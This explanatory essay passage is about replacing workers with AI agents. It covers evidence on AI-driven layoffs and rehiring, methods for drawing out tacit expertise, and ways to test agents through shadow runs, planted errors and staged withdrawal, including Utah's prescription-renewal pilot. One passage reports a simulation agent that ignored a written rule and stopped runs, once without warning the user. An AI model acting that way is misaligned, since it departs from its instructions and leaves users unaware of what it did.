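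Headlines can make such returns look more common than they are. The Next Web's headline says that Ford rehired 350 engineers, but its article includes new hires and promotions in that number, and Rogelberg adds that some came from suppliers. Ford's account mentions roughly 300 veterans and doesn't blame AI for the earlier problems. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), however, classes the defects as a direct consequence of using AI.

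*We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026) is an account by the chief executive of Syndio, an American company moving from consultancy towards AI products. In May 2026 the company eliminated several jobs, including that of Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist who had worked there for five years. It also gave other employees more responsibility and a quota, and several of them resigned. Vidales applied for one of the new openings in August and got it. By then the company needed people because it had misjudged how its remaining staff would react, not because AI had failed.

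Surveys suggest that many employers have changed their minds about replacing staff with AI. SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, paid for a survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that 19% of the Americans and 13% of the British said they had lost a job to AI and then been asked back by the same employer. Some of them may not have been rehired, and people may not know the real reason they lost a job. The survey also excluded people who were still unemployed.

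The American figure is hard to believe as a measure of how often this happens. About 160 million Americans have jobs, and 19% of them would be some 30 million people. American employers announced 116,175 job cuts that they attributed to AI in the first eight months of 2026, according to a count cited by Tilo (2026) in *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*. Announcements miss many layoffs, and the survey wasn't limited to 2026, but 30 million is about 260 times the announced total. Many respondents must have interpreted the question loosely or answered carelessly.

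Robert Half, a staffing firm, surveyed employers instead. Colacurcio cites its finding that three in ten had eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back. A company that cut 50 jobs and restored one would count the same as one that restored all 50. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in the result, as SHL does in persuading employers to assess their staff. Hiring managers' reasons for adding positions back included human oversight, relationship management and quality control, and only some of that is catching errors.

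Robert Half's 30% is easy to confuse with a prediction by the research firm Gartner that, by 2029, employers will need to rehire 30% of the workers they laid off because of AI. Robert Half's figure is a report about employers, not a forecast about workers.

### What a rehire can prove

Even a genuine rehire doesn't prove that the company was missing unrecorded repairs. The AI may have done the documented parts of the job badly, which seems to be roughly what happened at Klarna. Customers may prefer to deal with a person. The company may also have grown, cut too many people, or lost people it meant to keep, as Syndio did.

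Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told Bussewitz that employers who replace people with AI often miss the invisible work they do, such as sensing other people's moods, holding impromptu meetings and putting in extra effort. These could all help someone catch an error, as the canteen conversation did, but they also matter for other reasons. Summers was giving an informed opinion and didn't offer a count of errors.

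Ford probably did lose knowledge, since its executives had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. But the company made many other changes at the same time. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one organisation. Over several years it replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, and it brought suppliers into the design process earlier. Its largest gain in the JD Power study was in infotainment (screens and sound systems), which Ford credits to better software. Engineers who review hardware drawings probably contributed little to that gain.

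The veterans' new job also differs from an unrecorded repair because a weekly design review is a formal check. It may well catch the mistakes that experienced engineers used to catch by phoning each other about a drawing, but it may also catch mistakes that nobody caught before. Ford could find out by listing the faults that the veterans stop, checking which ones its automated tools had passed, and asking engineers who were there before the departures whether anyone would have spotted them at the time.

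### Replacements that nobody hears about

As with payroll systems, replacements that go well attract little scrutiny. A company may mention its savings to investors, but a reporter has little reason to return two years later and write that the invoices are still correct. Suppose 10% of companies that replace people with AI reverse the decision, and a reversal is 20 times as likely to make the news as a success. Then

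(0.10 × 20) / (0.10 × 20 + 0.90) ≈ 69%

of the stories would be about reversals, even though nine companies in ten had kept the AI.

Companies also hide some of their failures. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that firms don't always publicise a change of course, because shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts. Ford's executives discussed their mistake in the same week that the company topped the JD Power ranking, when they could present it as a problem they had solved. Companies with unsolved problems have less reason to discuss them publicly. Nobody knows how many companies have reversed cuts without announcing it, so it's unclear whether the published cases make replacing workers look worse or better than it is.

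Taobao's experiment is useful partly because the researchers had data on all the chats. The chats that workers handled or supervised became 3.2% shorter overall, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. Workers with the agent could also give more attention to the chats it couldn't take, and customers rated those chats slightly higher than before. Alibaba gave the agent to all its customer service workers the day after the experiment ended.

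## Can the fixes be drawn out of people beforehand?

The laundry company would spend less if it asked its clerk about the errors she fixes while she still works there. In a few minutes she could explain, for example, that the contractor's "Unit 4" is Unit 6 and that the pump service usually costs £700. She probably wouldn't mention the engineer's remark about the motor, because she heard it over lunch and didn't think of it as work. How much the company learns will depend on how it asks and whether she wants to tell.

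### What people can put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others, for example, but usually can't say how they do it. Polanyi added that witnesses could convey much of what they remembered of a face when the police had them choose among pictures of noses, mouths and other features. So someone who can't answer an open question may still be able to choose among specific options.

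In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps people from explaining it. People could put relational tacit knowledge into words but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, assume the listener already has it, or have never noticed they know it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. For example, someone can read the physics of balancing a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living or working in it. A cyclist in traffic has to know what local drivers expect of each other, which differs between cities and changes over time.

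Most of the clerk's repairs depend on relational knowledge, which an interview can draw out. Somatic knowledge matters more to a surgeon or a mechanic than to a clerk. Collective knowledge is the hardest to pass on. Suppose she took the engineer's remark seriously because he rarely complains, while his colleague grumbles about everything. She can tell an interviewer that, but the interview won't cover the new engineers who will be there in two years, whom she would have got to know over lunch.

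### Going back over one incident

An experienced person asked what the job involves may just describe the official procedure. The critical decision method avoids this by focusing on one real event. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 during a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The interviewer picks an unusual incident that called for expert judgment and goes through it with the person several times, asking about different aspects.

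AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a US government guide to a closely related method, describes the steps. The person first tells the story from beginning to end. The interviewer then makes a timeline of what happened, such as an alarm going off, and of what the person noticed and thought at each point. Finally, the interviewer asks detailed questions about the most informative moments.

At the laundry company, the interviewer might ask about the last invoice the clerk didn't pay in full. In her first account, she would say that she held back £3,000 for a motor. The timeline might show that the invoice arrived on Monday and she stopped the payment on Wednesday afternoon, so the interviewer would next ask what happened on Wednesday.

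The method is a form of cognitive task analysis, which looks for the decisions and cues behind the visible steps of a job. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) examined how nurses in neonatal intensive care recognise the start of NEC, a dangerous bowel disease in premature babies. Each early sign is a small change that is likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay, so a single sign means little. Expert nurses follow the signs over time and look for clusters. The teaching literature did little to help new nurses learn this, but the experts could describe it.

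### How much experts leave out

Surgeons have provided some of the best measurements of what experts omit, because they regularly have to explain operations to trainees. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons, all with reputations as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy. The researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, an interviewer went through the recordings with each surgeon and asked about the decisions behind each action. The researchers used these interviews to list 26 steps and 16 decisions, then checked how many each surgeon had covered while teaching.

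| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Some of these omissions are harmless. A teacher may not mention getting the patient's consent because every trainee knows about it. But the list of decisions also includes how hard the surgeon can push the instrument without causing harm. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to practice, because experts no longer have conscious access to the parts of a skill once it has become automatic. The list itself may be incomplete, since it came from the same three surgeons and can't include anything that all of them forgot even under questioning.

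*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) partly solved this problem by bringing in three more surgeons to help build the list. The operation was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck. Without prompting, the original three experts described an average of 20 of the 46 items on the list (44%). When an interviewer prompted them with structured questions, the average rose to 31 (66%), which still left out a third of the list.

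Interviewing several people should fill some of the gaps. If each of three experts missed a random 34% of the items, all three would miss only about 4% of them (0.34³). But experts with the same training probably forget the same things, so the real figure would be higher. The laundry company has only one clerk to interview, but it could also ask the engineers, the contractor and the clerk at the next desk what they tell her.

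Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared ways of asking ten trauma surgeons to describe an emergency repair of the main artery in the thigh. Surgeons who described it unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Others handled the instruments while they talked, which helped them recall the steps. A cognitive task analysis with one surgeon, chosen at random, gave an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the accounts from either group. With only one surgeon, it's hard to say how much of the difference was due to the method.

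Office workers may leave out less than surgeons do. The clerk had to stop and think before she phoned the contractor, so she is likely to remember the call. But she may well forget to mention that she reads "Unit 4" as Unit 6, because she has done it for years without thinking.

These interviews take a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise. At that rate, capturing three hours of the clerk's expertise would take about two and a half weeks.

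Asking about memorable incidents also misses the many repairs that are too small for anyone to remember, so researchers have tried asking about ordinary work instead. In *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, anaesthesia staff reflected on charts of busy but normal situations, with overlapping tasks and interruptions. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* used video clips of heart bypass operations to prompt nine experts, who came up with 137 items, including 43 pitfalls and 23 critical communications. Official procedures tend to omit such things. The study had no independent list for comparison, so the total doesn't show how much the experts missed.

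Other people seem to benefit from what experts say in such interviews. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a review of earlier studies, found five that had no control group and tested trainees' knowledge after training based on these interviews. All five reported a significant improvement, though trainees would probably have learned something from any course.

### Watching telephone operators

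An observer doesn't have to rely on what people remember. In the coronary care unit described earlier, about six days of observation found more recovered errors than months of incident reports. But an observer can easily miss a repair that happens rarely. If a repair happens at random *r* times a day on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in *t* days is

1 − e^(−*rt*)

If a repair happens on average once every 20 working days, an observer who watches for a week has a 22% chance of seeing it. The observer would have to stay for 60 working days, about three months, to have a 95% chance.

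Observers may also miss whatever they aren't looking for. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the usual safety surveys of pilots and air traffic controllers record threats and errors, but people often act before a threat appears. A newer survey used in Britain and Ireland records good practice by controllers, but only in five set areas, such as how they listen and how they scan what is in front of them.

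Michael Muller's research on telephone operators shows how much the choice of method can matter. The work described in *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators* began with a study at US West, an American telephone company. *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers* (Muller, Carr and colleagues, 1995) reports that study. Directory assistance operators looked up numbers for callers. Calls averaged less than half a minute, and telephone companies cared about savings of a tenth of a second.

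The team first mapped the job with the company's trainers, using cards to represent tasks. They included cards for the operator's goals and strategies, which an ordinary flow chart would leave out. Then they filmed ten operators for an hour each and asked them to watch the recordings and explain what they had been doing. They analysed 50 calls from each operator.

In 53% of the 500 calls, operators did what the researchers call knowledge work, such as working out what the caller needed or using their own knowledge of local places and organisations. When one caller asked for "Vialsystics", the operator guessed this meant vital statistics and asked whether the caller wanted birth records. Another operator asked about the type of traffic offence to find the right court. In more than half the calls, callers volunteered something beyond the name and town that operators were trained to ask for,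 and operators did more knowledge work on those calls.

Not all of this was error absorption, since helping someone with only a vague idea of a place isn't the same as correcting a mistake. But the finding held up reasonably well at a second office 700 miles away, with different equipment, where an observer found knowledge work in 41% of 410 calls. The observer had no recordings this time, so may have missed subtler cases.

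Earlier researchers had described a related job very differently. Toll operators help callers place calls and arrange payment, and one researcher wrote that "There is typically no problem solving involved." Those researchers used GOMS, which predicts how long a task takes by breaking it into goals, basic actions, methods and rules for choosing between methods. Their information came from watching expert operators, from the operators' training, and from videotapes of calls placed by people working for the telephone company (John, 1990).

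The models were very accurate at what they were built to do. *GOMS Precise of Project Ernestine* reports that they predicted a new workstation would be slower than the old one, and that the difference would vary with the type of call. A four-month field trial with 78,240 calls confirmed both predictions. The slowdown would have cost the telephone company NYNEX $2.4 million a year.

Muller and colleagues then watched one toll operator handle 128 calls and found knowledge work in 38% of them. The share was 17% for calls where the customer only needed to be connected and billed, and more than half for the others. During a forest fire in Montana, for instance, the operator helped a caller plan other ways to reach someone on the far side of the fire. The researchers suspect that the earlier models covered mainly the connecting and billing calls. One operator on one morning is thin evidence, but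 their suspicion would explain how the models could predict times so well and still miss much of the job.

Techniques that model the standard call "do not let the researcher know that something has been left out", in Nardi's summary of Muller's argument. US West's first prototype of a partly automated directory service assumed a standard call, and Nardi blames this assumption for the poor design. Muller's team changed the pace of the call and redivided the work between machine and operator. The new version did better than the first prototype on customer acceptance, operator acceptance and the time spent on each enquiry.

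Nardi doesn't say how large these improvements were. The comparison was between two automated versions, so it doesn't show whether either was better than an operator working alone. But the time saving is notable, because a company might expect calls to take longer if they allowed for problem solving.

### What pilots and controllers described

Holbrook and colleagues studied what pilots and controllers do on ordinary days to keep flights safe. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe a specific unplanned event during routine work. They also interviewed 12 control tower staff, who averaged 33 years' experience, and gave them a questionnaire. The researchers sorted the strategies into four groups.

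| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Anticipate | Predict that a standard arrival route won't work today; request another runway or airport |
| Monitor | Listen to other aircraft on the shared frequency; notice stress or inexperience in a voice |
| Respond | Change speed to suit another aircraft; delay a decision until more information arrives |
| Learn | Compare the situation with past flights; share information that others can use |

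Some of these actions mainly help other people. Pilots said that after hitting a bird they would announce it on the shared frequency, which took effort and did nothing for their own flight but warned the airport and the aircraft behind them.

The controllers said they did such things often. Ten of the 12 estimated they adapted in this way at least once per session, and a controller works several sessions in an eight-hour shift. At least once a week, nine made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified, and seven of them did so daily. At least once a day, eleven added extra safety margins, ten improvised on standard procedures, and only five invented workarounds.

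These estimates are probably a little high. The researchers had given the controllers a presentation on resilience beforehand, which may have led them to see resilient behaviour in much of what they did. The controllers also estimated their own behaviour from memory, and nobody checked how often it had prevented harm.

Holbrook and colleagues found no systematic method in use for capturing the experience behind these actions. All 12 controllers had filed incident reports, but none had focused on what went right. The form for NASA's reporting system offered 14 categories for what had gone wrong and only four for what the controller did about it, such as "provided assistance". When the researchers asked for more, the controllers suggested 16, including anticipating a problem and verifying a pilot's intentions. A better form would help only with events that people thought worth reporting, and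 most of them regarded adapting as part of the job.

Five years later, the pilots' routine contribution to safety was still "largely unstudied and underrecognized", a NASA team wrote in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024). ALPA is a pilots' union that campaigns against flying with fewer pilots. The article also calculates that pilots step in to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident that human error contributes to. The figures fit the following calculation, with 629,000 safe flights per accident, a malfunction on 20% of flights, and human error in 80% of accidents:

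629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

This treats every flight with a malfunction as one that the crew saved, so the true number of rescues must be much lower.

### Traces in the records

Computer records can cover thousands of cases, including rare ones that an observer would miss. NASA's researchers looked for two of the pilots' strategies in flight recorder data. They gave an algorithm data from 500 flights that had been too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down and 500 that hadn't. It estimated from moment to moment how likely each flight was to end up too fast. On some of the normal flights, this probability rose and then fell, which suggested that the crew had acted to prevent this. In one example, the speed setting was unusually high, and the probability dropped sharply once the setting was lowered.

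The other analysis covered 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots have to move the rudder and other control surfaces through their full range, but they can choose when. Nearly half did it at the same right-angled turn, and two thirds at one of five turns. The researchers suggest that pilots could see the runway and the queue from there and judge how long they had. The recorder data show a shared habit that no procedure required, but only the pilots could confirm the reason for it.

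Without that reason, it's hard to tell a helpful adjustment from a lapse. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% kept fully to the published route and heights for their arrival. Some of the crews that deviated may have been avoiding storms or following a controller's instructions. A manager who saw only the percentage might conclude that pilots are careless or that the procedures are bad.

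Office software keeps similar records. In *The SWORD Is Mightier Than the Interview* (2022), van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues describe 22 patterns in time-stamped records that may point to a workaround. They tried three of the patterns on hospital data, and two revealed actual workarounds. People still had to judge which of the unusual cases were workarounds, since an odd sequence of steps can also be a mistake or a rare but permitted route.

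The laundry company could start by comparing the invoices it receives with what it pays. In the constructed example, this would reveal five of the clerk's six repairs: the added order number, the missing £800, the halved service charge, the £3,000 on hold and the changed building. It wouldn't reveal the warning to the clerk at the next desk. The comparison works because the company keeps both the original and the corrected version. In the Tehran hospital, the chart might have shown only the corrected order.

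The records wouldn't show why she held back the £3,000, but an interviewer could use them to decide what to ask about. This could also save time, because the interviewer could pick twenty puzzling invoices and skip the thousands that she paid as billed.

### Interviews by language models

A language model could do much of the work that makes these interviews expensive, such as transcribing them, suggesting follow-up questions or even conducting them. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from interviews, mostly 10 to 15 minutes long, that Claude held with 1,250 professionals about how they used AI. The professionals mostly described AI as helping them with their work, whereas Anthropic's earlier analysis of conversations with Claude had found a more even split between helping with a task and doing it outright. The two groups were different, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone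 gave a false account, but it is a good reason to check interviews against records.

Such interviews show that a model can talk to many people cheaply, but not whether it can draw out what an expert would otherwise forget. To do that, it would have to notice a gap in a fluent account, and the earlier experiments on ambiguous requests suggest that this is difficult for models.

The surgical studies offer a way to test this. A model and a trained analyst could each interview surgeons about the same operation, and researchers could compare both sets of answers with a list built from other surgeons' accounts. Asking the surgeons whether the interview went well would be a poor substitute, because someone who has forgotten a step won't know that the interviewer missed it.

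A model could also collect explanations when no human interviewer would be there. For example, it could send the clerk a question whenever she changed an invoice. If she changed six a day and spent half a minute explaining each change, this would take her three minutes a day. Over several months, her answers would cover repairs she makes only occasionally, and she would give each reason while she still remembered it. But if she was busy or saw no benefit in explaining, her answers might become as uninformative as "would not scan".

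### Does it help to tell the agent?

Writing down what people know helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. Written rules helped the agents in SAP Signavio's small test. A larger test from June 2026 used software manuals, which leave much unsaid because their writers expect readers to know the field.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that simulate how atoms move in materials. One agent searched the manual of a widely used simulation program and then wrote scripts for the program. The researchers later added a second language model, the annotator, which marked the relevant passages and turned what the manual implied into explicit directions.

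The share of correct scripts rose from 1% to 66% in a task about lithium ions, from 42% to 72% in one about heat, and from zero to 19% in the hardest, which simulated copper settling on a surface. In the lithium task, the agent had usually confused two similar corrections and picked an option that removed the average movement of the wrong group of atoms. The simulation still ran and produced believable numbers. Human experts graded five of the scripts written without the annotator and found a silent error of this kind in all five.

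The annotator used GPT-5, while the agent writing the scripts used the smaller GPT-5-mini, so some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model rather than the explicit directions. The directions also weren't enough by themselves, since the share of correct scripts in the heat task rose further, to 95%, when other models also reviewed each script.

An agent may not follow even clear instructions. Park and colleagues gave the whole system a written expert procedure and ran it 30 times. It finished 22 runs without errors and four with minor ones, but the other four had silent errors. A single agent with the same written knowledge had silent errors in 12 of 30 runs. One rule was to continue a simulation if a measure of its reliability fell below 0.97. The system did so in some runs, but in three it stopped anyway and warned the user, and in one it stopped without a warning. The user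 had asked for a "quick" simulation, which may have influenced the system.

In another demonstration, a model extracted the procedure from a published article. A person then noticed that the simulated crystal lacked the disorder found in the real material, and the system corrected the simulation. The researchers conclude that experts should still review the work when the written knowledge is new.

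All of this knowledge was already in documents, at least by implication, but no annotator could have found the engineer's remark about the motor in the laundry company's manuals. The study still suggests that after interviewing the clerk, the company should turn her answers into specific directions. "Watch out for the pump contractor" is much less useful to an agent than "compare every visit on this contractor's invoices with past payments, whatever the invoice number". A parallel run could then show whether the agent follows the directions.

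### What the workers stand to lose

The surgeons were explaining their work to trainees who would not replace them the following month. The clerk is in a different position if she suspects that the company wants her answers for an agent. Suppose she earns £28,000 a year, would need six months to find a similar job, and thinks that a full account would raise her chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. The interview would then cost her £1,400 on average:

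0.10 × £14,000 = £1,400

A gift voucher won't make up for that. She can protect herself without lying by describing the official procedure, adding two or three harmless details and leaving out the canteen. Even willing experts leave out more than half of what they do, so an interviewer couldn't easily tell whether she had kept something back or just forgotten it. This is an argument from incentives, and none of the interview studies above tested it.

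People may also exaggerate. NASA was planning for aircraft with less human involvement, so pilots who knew this had a reason to overstate their contribution. Employees who hope to keep their jobs might do the same. A company can guard against this by checking accounts against records, though it will more often be able to confirm that a clerk changed an invoice than that she was right to.

Exposure can also harm people who keep their jobs. Nardi summarises research by Libby Bishop on how people use small deceptions and vagueness to spare each other's feelings, rearrange their schedules or slip away when they need to. If everything has to be explicit, they lose this room to adjust. Nardi writes, "Sometimes we need to have the freedom to not be accountable!" For example, if the clerk pays a struggling supplier a few days early and this goes on a list, a manager has to approve or forbid it. And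 if the company makes engineers put complaints on a form, some may stop complaining.

Keeping work hidden has drawbacks too. Nardi also describes a study by Kristina Westerberg of managers in Swedish home care, who solved many problems through an informal network of colleagues. A planned computer system supported only the formal hierarchy. It could have helped the network as well, but nobody discussed this because the network was not officially recognized.

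US West dealt with some of these worries by involving the operators' union. The union chose the ten operators for the main study, and the researchers checked their results with its representatives. The company and the union were also developing descriptions of other jobs as knowledge work, so operators could hope the study would raise the standing of their own job.

Confidentiality may encourage people to speak, but it can make their answers less useful. An American system for sharing aviation safety data removes the airline's name and the time of the flight from much of its data to protect crews and companies from punishment. Holbrook and colleagues note that researchers therefore cannot reliably match the data with other records, which they would need to do to learn what happened and why. The only clerk who handles the pump contractor's bills could not be anonymous anyway.

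Before it asks, the laundry company could instead guarantee her job for two years, or employ her to keep the agent's directions up to date. If it also promised not to discipline her for anything she revealed, she could mention the repairs that break a rule.

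## How can a team test an agent before the people leave?

Even a clerk with a guaranteed job will forget some of her repairs when asked about them, and others happen too rarely for an observer to see. The laundry company can find more of them by trying the agent while she is still there to explain what it gets wrong. The company can run the agent alongside her, test both on known errors, or have her step back gradually while it counts the mistakes that turn up later.

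### Running the agent alongside the staff

In a parallel run, only the staff's decisions take effect. At the laundry company it could work like this:

1. The company saves a copy of every invoice as it arrives. The agent works from the copies and records its decisions where the clerk can't see them.
2. The clerk handles the same invoices as usual.
3. Each day, somebody compares the amounts paid, the buildings charged, the payments held and the queries raised.
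4. For every difference, this person looks for the cause in the documents and asks the clerk about it while she still remembers the case.
5. The company removes the cause or decides that a person must keep that part of the work. It then checks whether the difference comes back on later invoices.

Tracing the cause of each disagreement takes the most time, but a tally would be of little use without it. If the agent pays £3,000 for the motor and the clerk holds the payment, the tally only goes up by one. Asking the clerk why she held it tells the company about the engineer's remark in the canteen, and the company can then give engineers a way to stop a payment. Some disagreements will turn out to be the clerk's mistakes, such as a duplicate bill that she paid and the agent refused.

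The team needs to test the agent on the saved copies because the clerk's repairs could otherwise make it look better than it is. If she has already added a missing order number, the agent doesn't have to find it. Even the copies can reflect her earlier work, since a contractor she phoned in April may send cleaner invoices in July. That would make the trial easier than the job will be once she stops making those calls.

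The comparison also misses any error that the clerk and the agent both make. The team should check a random sample of the decisions on which they agree against outside evidence, such as by asking laundry managers whether the work was done in their building.

Researchers call it a silent trial, or shadow mode, when a hospital runs AI software without using its results in patients' care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service. The team hid the software's results from radiologists and other clinicians, reviewed them afterwards, and used the findings to choose settings and prepare safety documents. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer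 checked the software's results against what was wrong with the patients. There were no formal guidelines for running such trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, would like silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

A silent trial can't show how a system would change other people's work, because nobody acts on its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent trials can't directly establish whether software saves pathologists time. An agent that asks questions is even harder to test this way. Somebody on the project team could answer its emails, but would probably answer more carefully than a busy site manager would.

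### How long a trial has to be

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake once in every 2,000 invoices, at random. The chance that a trial of *n* invoices contains none of these mistakes is

(1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

The laundry company handles 10,000 invoices a year, which gives the following times.

| Invoices in the trial | Time needed | Chance of no serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 9 days | 88% |
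| 500 | 2½ weeks | 78% |
| 2,000 | 10 weeks | 37% |
| 6,000 | 7 months | 5% |

A trial of 500 invoices can turn up no serious mistakes even if the agent would make several a year. An agent that made 60 a year would have about a 5% chance of getting through the trial without one. If it made one serious mistake in every 2,000 invoices, or five a year, the trial would usually contain none.

Somebody also has to recognise the mistake. If the person comparing the decisions notices only half of the serious mistakes, the chance that a 500-invoice trial reveals none rises to 88%.

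The company could test the agent on more cases by giving it last year's invoices, which would take days instead of months. This works well for duplicates and wrong prices. But the records may already include the clerk's corrections, and nobody will remember why she held a particular payment.

Some mistakes also appear only at certain times of the year. An agent may handle every invoice correctly until the company closes its annual accounts in December. A trial from January to July would miss any mistakes it makes then, however many invoices the trial covers.

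### Planting known errors

A team can plant errors instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. It collects past errors, changes the names and amounts, and mixes them into ordinary invoices. It blocks the payments so no money goes out. The clerk and the agent then handle the same invoices without being told which contain planted errors, and the team counts how many errors each catches and how many correct invoices each queries.

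Suppose the team plants 60 errors: 30 duplicate bills, 20 wrong prices and 10 bills for faulty parts. The clerk catches 20 duplicates, 16 wrong prices and 9 faulty parts, or 75% overall. The agent catches all 30 duplicates and 19 wrong prices but none of the faulty parts, or 82% overall. But if each missed duplicate costs £100 and each missed faulty part £3,000, the company would lose far more money with the agent.

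For a fair test, the team would have to plant information about the faulty parts as well as the parts themselves. An engineer would need to complain about a part over lunch, as engineers normally do. If the team instead wrote "faulty" on the invoice, the agent might catch all ten, but the test would leave out the difficulty it was meant to measure.

Airports have used planted faults for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Some of the inserted images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. Invented invoices can also look unrealistic, for example if every planted duplicate has the same layout.

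The number of planted errors also matters, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. If half of the test invoices contain errors, the clerk will probably catch a larger share than she would on a normal day, and the company will hold the agent to a higher standard than its own staff have met in normal work. Planting a few errors a week over several months would give a fairer comparison.

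A team can plant 20 copies of a one-in-2,000 error in an afternoon, whereas the laundry company would wait about four years for 20 real ones. But the team can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. A parallel run may reveal unfamiliar errors, which the team can then plant in later tests. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* combines the methods similarly, placing tests with deliberately difficult images, such as scans badly distorted by metal, in the silent stage before any live use.

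### Letting people step back in stages

In a staged withdrawal, the agent's decisions take effect while people check less and less of its work. The laundry company would first spend a few months counting the corrections people make later in the process, such as charges moved between buildings and refunds requested from suppliers. It would keep counting while the clerk checks each of the agent's decisions before payment, then each one after payment, and finally only a sample. The company should decide in advance how many corrections would make it return to the previous stage, and keep the clerk on the payroll so that it can.

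It's better to stay at each stage for several months than to react to one bad month, because monthly counts vary by chance. If people normally make ten corrections a month and nothing has changed, there is about a 14% chance of seeing 14 or more in a given month. The chance of averaging 14 or more a month over three months, or at least 42 in total, is only about 2%.

In January 2026, Utah began withdrawing doctors in stages from some prescription renewals. An AI system from Doctronic, an American health technology company, renews patients' existing prescriptions. The patient photographs the pill bottle or label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and allergies. The system can't start new drugs or renew controlled ones, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence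 Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages of the withdrawal.

| Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor. From the second stage, Doctronic must measure how often they do this, which gives a direct count of the corrections pharmacists make after the AI system has acted.

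After seven months the pilot was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewing doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is bound to make the system look better, because the procedure, as Fierce Healthcare describes it, sends a case to a second doctor only if the first has objected. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved.

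The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a patient's dizziness, a doctor reading the record would have no reason to object. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, warned the state's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If a doctor separately questioned some of the same patients during a parallel run, the results would show how often the system missed something.

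On the other hand, Doctronic argues in the agreement that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient about side effects could catch problems that ordinary practice misses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also makes a comparison with ordinary practice. When it considers whether the system should need a patient's existing medical record, it looks at the information people usually have when they renew a prescription.

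The first stage is too short to find rare mistakes. If the system made one dangerous mistake per 2,000 patients, there would be an 88% chance of none among the first 250 patients and a 54% chance of none among the first 1,250. After that, doctors would review at most a tenth of renewals, so they would never see most of the dangerous mistakes. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a 10% sample too, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal in that stage.

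Still, the pilot has already led to changes. The state removed one drug from the list and arranged for outsiders to check the reported data, which had come from Doctronic's own doctors, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides that officials prepared for the medical board. Doctronic analysed each disagreement and rated its risk. About three months in, all the reported cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

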